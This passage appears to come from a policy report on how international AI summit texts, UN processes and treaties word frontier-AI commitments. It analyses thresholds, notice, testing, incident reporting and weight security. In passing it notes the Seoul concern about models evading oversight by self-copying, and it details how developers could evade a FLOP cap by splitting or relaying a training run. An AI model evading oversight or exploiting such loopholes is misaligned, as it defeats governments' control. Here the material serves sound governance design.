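A panel would also deter governments that sign because they expect the meaning never to be settled. In the same example, B could sign for publicity worth half a unit, even if it was sure to lose the argument over meaning, because that argument was unlikely to be settled. If a panel were certain to decide, B would expect −4 + 0.5 = −3.5 units and would not sign.

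## How have international texts on frontier AI been worded, and what came of them?

Governments adopted a joint text at each of four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The number of countries supporting the text grew from 28 to 90, while the content about frontier AI shrank until the New Delhi text had none.

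| Summit text | Countries | US | China | What states undertook on frontier AI | Date set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 | Yes | Yes | They "resolve" to cooperate and "as appropriate act" | Another meeting in 2024 |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 | Yes | No | They "plan" to identify thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit |
| Paris | 58 | No | Yes | They "note" earlier voluntary commitments | None |
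| New Delhi | 90 | Yes | Yes | Nothing | None |

The counts leave out the European Union, which accepted all four texts. The first and the last are the only ones that both the United States and China accepted.

### Bletchley

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier AI mainly as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". "Today's" could refer to November 2023 or to whenever the declaration is read. On the first reading, the category now includes many models that anyone can download. On the second, it covers only the newest models, so a dangerous model drops out once competitors overtake it. Nobody has had to choose between these readings, because the declaration gives governments no specific duty towards models in the category.

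The participants saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were particularly concerned about biotechnology and cybersecurity. They also said AI offered enormous opportunities. Natorski finds this pairing of opportunities and risks throughout AI diplomacy. It lets governments with different priorities each quote the part they prefer.

They were much more guarded about action. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, and each country's policies may differ according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

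The participants gave developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not name anyone to check the tests. The declaration covers the development of AI as well as its deployment, but does not mention training runs or computing power.

### Seoul

The 2024 AI Seoul Summit began with a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU. The next day, ministers from a larger group issued the more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had accepted the Bletchley text but did not sign the ministerial statement. China sent representatives and joined the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

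The ministers recognized that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for instance by copying itself without explicit human approval. Evaluators can test whether a model copies itself, so this wording was more precise than the Bletchley Declaration. But the ministers did not define how much help is meaningful or when a risk becomes severe.

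The ministers left the second question for later and, unusually, set a date. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They could have met this commitment by holding a few workshops. The British press release nevertheless described the statement as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds for frontier AI development and deployment". The statement does not call the thresholds shared, so a government could also read it as letting each country set its own.

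The ministers also acknowledged their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI, but only for "commercially or publicly available" models. This clause would not cover a model that a developer trains and uses only internally. The clause on thresholds has no such limit.

The companies accepted firmer wording. Sixteen of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" and to publish the details before the summit in France. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it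 could not keep the risks below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the only text from the four summits that sets a condition for stopping both development and deployment. But each company decides what risk is intolerable, so it can comply by setting the threshold high. There was also some confusion about what the companies had agreed to. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, described the thresholds as points beyond which companies "won't release their models". Under that reading, a company could finish training a model it considered intolerably risky and keep it for its own use.

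### Paris and New Delhi

In the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025), participants at the Paris summit commend the first two summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They do not mention frontier AI or thresholds. The risks they undertake to keep working on are risks to information integrity, and they mention model development only as something a new public-interest platform will support. A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

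The United States and Britain refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025), seemingly for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance. Singapore had likewise objected to vague wording in the UNESCO talks.

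A year later, all the major powers endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. The Indian foreign ministry lists 90 countries, including Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list has grown slightly since The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a total of 88 two days after the summit. The Week also noted that India had shifted the emphasis from frontier risks to AI's uses in economic development.

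The declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety". It mentions training people, such as public officials, but not training AI models. It repeatedly describes its initiatives and guidelines as voluntary, and the endorsing governments only "take note" of most of them. On security, they recognize the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks", without defining either.

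Governments had settled nearly all of this before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, is almost identical to the final text but leaves the list of countries blank.

The drafters got the United States and China to agree to the same text mainly by leaving out the subject on which they disagree, rather than by using ambiguous wording.

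### What happened to the thresholds?

The governments that signed in Seoul had not agreed on a common threshold by the time of the Paris summit, and neither of the later summit texts contains one.

One reason is that the task was hard. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts were still divided over the role of compute thresholds more than a year after Seoul. Some liked them because outsiders can verify them, while others thought developers could game them and progress would soon make them ineffective. The experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable, but they did not agree on what a company should do after crossing a threshold.

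Politics had also changed by the Paris summit, which came three weeks after President Trump took office. The French hosts had a much broader agenda than the British and South Korean hosts of the earlier summits. The Seoul statement had not named anyone to write the proposals, so no official was accountable when they did not appear. It is hard to say which of these factors mattered most.

Some governments did set thresholds, but separately. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The clause is firm, but the number triggers these duties and does not mark a level of risk that the EU considers intolerable. It also did not result from the Seoul promise, since EU negotiators had already agreed on it in December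 2023. An analysis on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends that the European Commission update the number and explore thresholds based on what models can do.

California followed the companies' approach more closely. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer still chooses the thresholds.

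Several companies, including Meta, published frameworks just before the Paris deadline, and some signatories missed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, examined the leading developers' frameworks that November. It found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework used qualitative descriptions of how far a model could "uplift" someone trying to cause severe harm and gave few details of the analysis behind them. Two evaluators could run the same test and disagree about whether the result counts as uplift.

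Meta made a more consequential choice of words when it based its framework's thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. Under that wording, a model does not meet the threshold if a competitor has already released one that provides the same dangerous help. Each company could then justify a release by pointing to the others' models.

So the promise to set thresholds had quite different results for companies and ministers. Many companies published something, because each could write its own text and had a public deadline. The ministers needed a common answer and still don't have one in late 2026.

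### The UN track

The UN process includes every country, but it has produced very little on frontier AI. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote: an American-drafted one in March on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and a Chinese-drafted one in July on helping countries build AI capacity. The American text called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. This language is fairly strict about use but sets no limit on training. Neither resolution treats frontier models as a separate category.

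In September 2024, states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, again without a vote. It confined them to civilian uses of AI and asked the panel for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members and the United States voted against the appointments.

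States had designed the Dialogue's first meeting, in July 2026, to end with a summary by its co-chairs, so delegates did not have to negotiate a binding text. The meeting evidently did not settle the question of a multilateral framework, because António Guterres was still asking governments for one in September.

The panel may prove more useful than the Dialogue, because if ministers ever return to the question of severe risk, they will need an assessment of the evidence that neither Washington nor Beijing can easily dismiss as the other's propaganda. But the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so it cannot set the threshold for them.

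### A binding treaty with a choice in it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike the summit texts, the convention will bind the countries that ratify it. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed by March 2026, but none had ratified, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?*. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, which signed under President Biden. China has not signed.

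The convention's drafters could not agree on how to treat private companies. Some governments, including that of the United States, wanted the treaty to cover mainly public bodies, while others wanted the same rules for everyone. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

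This clause is as open as many of UNESCO's. A government could argue that voluntary guidance for its AI industry is an appropriate measure. Both sides could therefore sign the text, but each party also has to declare which of the two options it has chosen, so other countries and its own citizens can see the disagreement.

But the treaty would do little about frontier training. It exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments can also exclude activities that protect their national security. A developer could therefore train a very dangerous model without falling under the treaty until it tested or released the model, and perhaps not even then if the government wanted the model for defence.

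### The United States and China at the end of 2026

President Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 were mixed. In September he rejected proposals from the heads of several leading AI companies for a coordinated slowdown (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 21 September he wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*, 2026).

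Trump sounded more flexible by early November, when Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Ten days later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Both quotations are from *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard.

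These remarks are compatible if a guardrail is something weaker than robust regulation. "Guardrails" is ambiguous, since one government could take it to mean mandatory testing and another a company's own policy. The American government might therefore accept a voluntary text that used the word. But the condition about China suggests Washington would reject the strict reading as soon as it risked slowing American developers.

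The same Bloomberg report describes how Washington acts when it wants a restriction to work. That month, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced AI chips to customers there. The aim was to stop China from getting round American controls by using computing power abroad. The rule specifies the countries, the product and the deciding authority. The United States could impose it without an international agreement because American companies design the chips.

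China's position is less clear. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that, before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's. China has accepted three of the four summit texts, and Xi called in November for AI to remain under human control.

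Both accounts could be partly right. A government can support international rules in speeches and still prefer no limits on its own developers. While the United States refuses robust regulation, China can call for cooperation without being asked to sign anything strict. Its willingness to accept limits on training remains largely untested.

### Do repeated declarations wear out?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that declarations like these have started to do harm. He thinks each new declaration on AI has less influence on behaviour when no enforcement follows, just as each banknote buys less when a central bank prints money faster than the economy grows. In Aesop's fable, the villagers stop responding because the boy lied about the wolf. With AI the danger is real, but people have learned that nobody will do anything about it.

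Floridi sees several ways this happens. People lose interest when every summit is called "historic". Companies and governments attend because attending commits them to nothing and staying away looks bad, but their incentives don't change. The public assumes that somebody is in charge, and campaigners spend their limited time on advisory panels. Politicians can answer demands for binding law by pointing to the latest declaration.

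Floridi cites the technology industry's attempts to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019 as a precedent. He thinks the codes and ethics boards of those years changed almost nothing at the top of the companies, and that the remedy was binding European law. He advised or sat on several of these bodies, so he is partly criticizing his own work.

Floridi does not object to all soft law. Non-binding data protection guidelines, for example, shaped the EU's later privacy law. Floridi calls texts that lead towards binding rules "iterative" and those that merely take the place of rules "substitutive". Early signs that a text is iterative include a review date, a timetable for a binding instrument, responsibilities for named actors, and a duty to monitor or report. Floridi classes UNESCO's recommendation and all four summit texts as substitutive.

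Some of these verdicts are a little harsh. Floridi finds no monitoring in UNESCO's case, but the organisation's constitution requires states to report. The Seoul ministers set themselves a task and a deadline, which is most of what a review clause would do. But their failure to deliver supports Floridi's broader argument better than a missing clause would, because it shows that a deadline did not help once the signatories lost interest.

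Supporters of the summits can point to the scientific report and the AI safety institutes they helped to create. A British minister told the UK Parliament that Bletchley had led to the report, on frontier AI and under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and that Britain had launched the first institute. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, according to the UK government. The institutes test AI models, so they have done more for safety than any paragraph of the declaration. Governments could have set them up without a joint text, but the summits gave them a reason to hurry.

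The claim about shared vocabulary is weaker. The terms "frontier AI" and "severe risks" entered the texts in 2023 and 2024 and were gone by 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June. Researchers and companies still use the terms, but governments dropped them from their joint texts before building on them.

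Floridi's explanation for the decline is also hard to test, because the declarations' content changed as their number grew. If the New Delhi text has little influence, the reason may be that people have grown tired of declarations or that it contains no demands. The change of American government and the priorities of the later hosts could explain the weaker content even if declarations had lost no credibility. To separate these causes, someone would have to find a later declaration with demands as specific as Seoul's and see whether governments took it less seriously than they would have in 2024.

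Floridi accepts that the argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. There is no sign of this between countries on frontier AI so far. Within countries, California's law is at least one plausible case, since it made it a legal duty for companies to publish their own thresholds, a practice that companies had accepted in Seoul. Several developers already had such policies before Seoul, so the summit deserves only part of the credit. The companies' text was also firm enough for a legislature to use, whereas the ministers had promised only to consider proposals, which left nothing to enact.

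## Which frontier AI commitments could survive ambiguous wording?

States could use ambiguous wording for much of a commitment to protect model weights or report incidents, but for very little of a limit on training. The difference comes from how much a government loses if it complies and a rival doesn't. A developer that guards its models well benefits whatever its rivals do, but one that stops training while its rivals continue may lose its lead.

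### How the setting differs from UNESCO's

| | UNESCO's recommendation | A limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join | A simple majority, with no country essential | The few countries with leading developers |
| Cost of complying | Mostly staff time and consultants | Lost revenue, capability and perhaps military advantage |
| Gain from cheating while others comply | Almost none | Possibly a lasting lead |
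| Speed of change | Most clauses still make sense after five years | A threshold can go out of date in a year or two |

Nearly half of UNESCO's members stayed away from the drafting sessions without weakening the result much. A limit on AI training is far more vulnerable to countries staying out. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

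### Why a race needs assurance

Suppose states A and B agree to limit training, and each can either comply or secretly keep racing. In arbitrary units, the outcomes are worth:

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4 each | A −3, B 5 |
| A races | A 5, B −3 | 1 each |

Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. But A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and −3 by holding back. The same is true of B, so a promise alone won't stop either state from racing.

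Inspections can change this. Suppose they expose a secret race with probability *d*, early enough for the other state to start training again, so that both get a payoff of 1. If A thinks B will comply with probability *q*, A expects 4*q* + (1 − *q*)(4*d* − 3) from complying and *q*(5 − 4*d*) + (1 − *q*) from racing. Complying is at least as good as racing when *q* is 4(1 − *d*)/3 or more. A therefore has to be about 67% sure that B will comply if the chance of detection is 50%, but only about 13% sure if it is 90%. If the chance of detection is below 25%, A will race even if it is certain that B will comply.

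An ambiguous limit makes both probabilities worse. A's satellites might show a huge data centre running in B, but if B reads the limit loosely, A can't tell whether B has breached it. B might also keep training in good faith under its own reading, which would hurt A as much as cheating would.

The numbers are based on the assumption that winning is worth having. Scher and colleagues fear that even the country that built a superintelligence could not control it. If both governments believed this, racing alone might be worth 3 instead of 5, and A would comply without inspections if it was at least 80% sure that B would too. A shared view of the danger therefore helps a great deal, but each side still needs good reason to trust the other.

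Countries can follow shared ethical principles without assurance that others will do the same. If a city in Chile checks its housing software for bias, its residents benefit even if other countries don't check theirs.

### One training run, three clauses

Take a developer with 100,000 AI chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. It keeps 40% of that capacity busy for 90 days:

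100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds × 90 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the run passes 10²⁶ on day 29. Whether outsiders can tell that a commitment covers this run depends on the wording:

| The clause covers | When outsiders could tell | The developer's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Frontier models" | After release, by comparing it with rival models | "Our competitors' models are better" |
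| "Models posing severe risk" | After tests that everybody accepts | "Our safeguards make the risk acceptable" |
| "Training above 10²⁶ FLOP" | From the plan, or on day 29 | "You have miscounted" |

A developer may not know whether the model it is training will count as a "frontier model", because it can't be sure how good the model will be or what its competitors will release in the meantime. "Severe risk" also has the problem that the Seoul ministers used the idea without agreeing on how serious a risk must be to count as severe. Under either clause, the training run can finish before anyone establishes that the clause applied.

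The developer can still dispute a number, but the dispute is much smaller. Suppose outsiders know how many chips the developer has but can only guess that it uses 30–50% of their capacity. They would estimate a total of 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and conclude that the run passes the threshold between day 24 and day 39, so they could tell that the clause applies even with this poor evidence.

The drafters do have to say what they are counting. If they count the chips' maximum capacity instead of the calculations actually performed, the same run passes 10²⁶ on day 12. Chips can also perform more operations per second if they use less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues therefore count the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

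If two firms split the run, each using 50,000 chips for the 90 days, each performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both still pass the threshold, but not until day 58. Even three equal shares would be slightly too large, and it would take four firms to get every share below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Firms could evade the threshold more effectively by taking turns. One firm could train on all 100,000 chips for 28 days, stop just short of the threshold and hand the weights to a second firm, which trains for another 28 days. Together they would put about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP into one model without either exceeding the threshold. To prevent this, the clause should count all the training that went into a model's weights, regardless of who did it or where. The wording "models posing severe risk" has an advantage here because it covers the finished model however many firms worked on it.

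### What each commitment has to fix

| Commitment | Can stay open | Must be fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | Reasons; which ministry collects notices | Planned FLOP, days before the start, recipient |
| Limit or pause | Reasons; national licensing method | Limit, what counts towards it, who can lift it |
| Testing before deployment | Test methods; national institutions | Meaning of deployment, dangers tested for, deadline, who sees the results, who has to prove what |
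| Incident reports | How to investigate; penalties | List of incidents, when the clock starts, recipient |
| Security of weights | Reasons; technical methods | Models covered, whether publication is allowed, what testers measure, date and recipient of results |

For almost any frontier AI commitment, governments can leave open why they support it, as in an incompletely theorized agreement, provided they agree on what counts as a large training run or an incident.

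### Notice of large training runs

A duty to give notice is a far lighter burden on a developer than a limit, because the developer can still go ahead with the run. How useful the notice is depends largely on the deadline, and "in good time" could mean either 30 days before the run starts or only when it passes 10²⁶ FLOP. In the example, other governments would have 120 days before the run ends under the first reading and 61 days under the second.

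Naming the recipient matters because notices contain commercially valuable information. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how quickly its models had improved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A developer would have more reason to agree to notify one small office in confidence than to send a notice that every member government could read. Singapore made much the same point at UNESCO about the clause on sharing code.

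Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a government must report the planned FLOP and give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Few governments would accept this as a first step. A short form giving the location, start date and planned FLOP would be more realistic, though easier to falsify.

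### Limits and pauses

A limit on training has the least room for ambiguity, because developers would give up the most by complying and gain the most by cheating. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps are common in international agreements because they prevent disputes about the meaning of words. One of their precedents is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The number alone wasn't enough, and the two countries ratified the treaty only in 1990, after agreeing on better ways to measure an explosion.

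The condition for ending a pause is much harder to quantify. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others to prohibit the most dangerous development until "adequate safety and control mechanisms" exist. "Adequate" is as ambiguous as "competent", but this may be tolerable if the text specifies what happens while governments disagree. If training stays banned until both the United States and China agree that the mechanisms are adequate, a government that reads the word loosely can't restart alone. The word would be nearly useless in a clause that let each country decide for itself.

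Under the conditional treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, training continues unless AI safety institutes pause it because the risks are "unacceptable". If the institutes argue for two months about whether a risk is acceptable, a 90-day run could be two thirds complete before they decide. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the developer to wait for the institutes' decision.

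### Testing before deployment

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, identifies testing before release as the strongest point of agreement among governments. It finds a shared instinct that models should be tested "by someone" for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. But the phrase "competent review" leaves open who would do the testing, so this agreement may not go very deep.

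In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. "Up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that provides one day of access has arguably complied. A minimum of 30 days would be a firm clause, even in a voluntary framework.

There are good reasons to leave the test methods open. Nobody knows how to write tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's results considerably. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that the British institute has stated that tests cannot certify that a system is safe. If negotiators wrote a method into a text in 2026, they might therefore lock in a bad test. Different national methods could also reveal problems that a single method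 would miss.

States do need to agree on whether governments must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes the burden will fall on governments. He warns that a high score on a biology test doesn't prove that a model could help a non-expert make a weapon, and recommends working backwards from tests that would convince policymakers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If a test is inconclusive, the developer can release the model under Righetti's approach but not under theirs. The wording "Developers should test models for severe risks" is compatible with both approaches, so it leaves the most common kind of disagreement unresolved.

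"Deployment" also needs a definition. A developer that gives 5,000 of its own engineers access to a model has not released it to the public, but the model could already do damage if it escaped their control. The clause could define deployment as any use beyond the training and testing teams.

### Incident reports

Incident reporting is probably the best place to start. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts. They found that the most feasible areas for cooperation in the near future are capacity-building, incident reporting and shared classifications of risk. Countries can cooperate on all three without exchanging sensitive details or access to computing power. The experts were not negotiators, so their view is only moderate evidence, but it fits the race analysis. Telling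 other governments about an accident may embarrass the developer, but it doesn't make the reporting country fall behind.

It also fits the agreement between the United States and China to discuss a notification mechanism. The Strategic Foresight Group, the think tank whose proposed global compact GCSP describes, favours a reporting window of about 72 hours, which is roughly what New York's RAISE Act already uses.

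A 72-hour reporting deadline is only useful if everyone knows when the 72 hours begin. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March, engineers notice odd network traffic on 20 March, and an investigation confirms the theft on 5 April. The report is due on 4 March, 23 March or 8 April, depending on whether the 72 hours run from the theft, the suspicion or the confirmation. The first deadline would pass before anyone suspected a theft, and the third would give the developer a reason to investigate slowly. Counting from the first reasonable suspicion seems best, even though "reasonable" is slightly open to interpretation.

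Some of the incident types that GCSP suggests are clearer than others. "Unauthorized model weight exfiltration", which means theft of the weights, is fairly clear. "Behaviors outside intended limits" could cover every wrong answer a chatbot gives, so one company might report thousands of events a week and another none. The drafters could start with three or four clear types and add others as investigators gain experience. They could also ask for only a few facts within 72 hours and leave the full explanation until governments have worked out how to protect secrets.

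Reporting depends on trust in companies, which usually learn of an incident first. The experts whom Ebner and colleagues surveyed ranked companies last on the qualities needed for governance, mainly because of their profit motive and lack of transparency and accountability. Giving employees a right to report directly to the named office would reduce this dependence, and governments could leave the details to national law.

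### Security of model weights

Developers already want to keep thieves away from their model weights, so a loosely worded security clause would do less harm than a loosely worded limit. Governments can also leave the security methods open, because a text that named specific locks and software would soon be out of date and would give attackers useful information. The text could instead require an independent team to try, within a year, to steal a test file stored the same way as the weights, and to report the result to a named authority. Each country could then choose its own protections and its own team.

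The US and China may already have some agreement to build on. In May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. Neither country gains if terrorists obtain a model from the other, so they have much less reason to compete over this commitment.

An ambiguous clause would be a poor way to handle the difficult question of whether a developer may publish its weights, because the damage is permanent by the time governments find out what each of them meant. "Developers should secure the weights of advanced models" could mean that nobody may publish them, or only that developers should protect whatever they choose to keep private. Two governments could sign this text and then disagree about every public release. As of mid-2025, developers had trained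 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, who note that the weights of many are openly available and cannot be recalled.

### The case against fixed numbers

The best argument for open wording is that developers need less and less computing power to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after slightly more than a year, a developer could match the model in the example, which took 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using less than 10²⁶. The new model would not trigger the clause.

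A newer estimate, from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), is lower. They trained small models using combinations of training methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the example would drop below the threshold after about 22 months. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than the threshold, so the rate for frontier models could be quite different.

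Progress can also change speed abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an article for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year on a logarithmic scale. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

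The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Under either explanation, the loss figures alone don't show how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date. If loss fell because OpenAI used more computing power, the threshold would cover the new models. It would miss them only to the extent that OpenAI got more out of the same computing power.

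Pachocki suggested that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss, unlike one on FLOP, would account for better algorithms and data. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on behalf of Anthropic that loss has drawbacks too. It does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

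That omission is serious. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Anthropic worries that developers under a loss limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which is harder to align, and use the waiting time to find better training methods. Mowshowitz says loss scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because their models divide text into different units and learn from different data. States would need a common test text and would have to stop developers from training on it.

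So every available number misses something. Negotiators should use several, such as a FLOP limit that counts reinforcement learning and a capability score for finished models, and make them easy to change. Replacing the numbers with the phrase "frontier models" would be worse, because outsiders can't apply it before or during training.

### Annexes that a technical body can update

States can keep a stable rule in the main text and put the numbers in an annex that they can revise. Paragraph 64 of UNESCO's recommendation calls for testable levels of safety but doesn't set any, so it resembles a main text with no annex. The important design choice is who can change the annex when a leading country objects.

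Scher and colleagues would give this work to a technical body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The head of the body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and each member would have a veto. If the body lowered the threshold to stop the run in the example and the developer's government vetoed the change, the run would be delayed by a month. The body could use that month to show other governments its evidence, but it couldn't keep the threshold up to date against the wishes of either country.

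Other proposals set a regular schedule. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions might be necessary every couple of months, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. If efficiency triples every year, a threshold is about 20% too high after two months and three times too high after a year. Annual meetings therefore look too infrequent, even if the delegates always agree.

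The same review cites the EU's AI Act as a precedent because the Act leaves revisions of its threshold to the EU's AI Office. But member countries accepted EU institutions long before anyone proposed an AI law, and no such institution has authority over the United States and China.

States could agree that a change takes effect unless every council member rejects it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this rule in its disputes, where members adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree not to. The rule makes it very hard for one government to block a decision, but a government may find another way. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. Losing governments could then escape a ruling by appealing it.

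Alternatively, the original deal could lower the threshold by two thirds each year unless the parties agreed to keep it unchanged. It would fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. Governments would know the schedule before they signed, and each reduction would take effect without a vote. The fixed rate would sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's sudden acceleration suggests, but the parties could agree to suspend it if it was too strict.

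### What existing proposals fix and leave open

A framework convention postpones more than an annex does, because states leave whole obligations for later. They first adopt a treaty with fairly general duties, then specify these in protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think this may be the most tractable form for an AI treaty, but warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid with a wide scope, but with specific obligations and ways of carrying them out on issues where states already converge.

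| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Who fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
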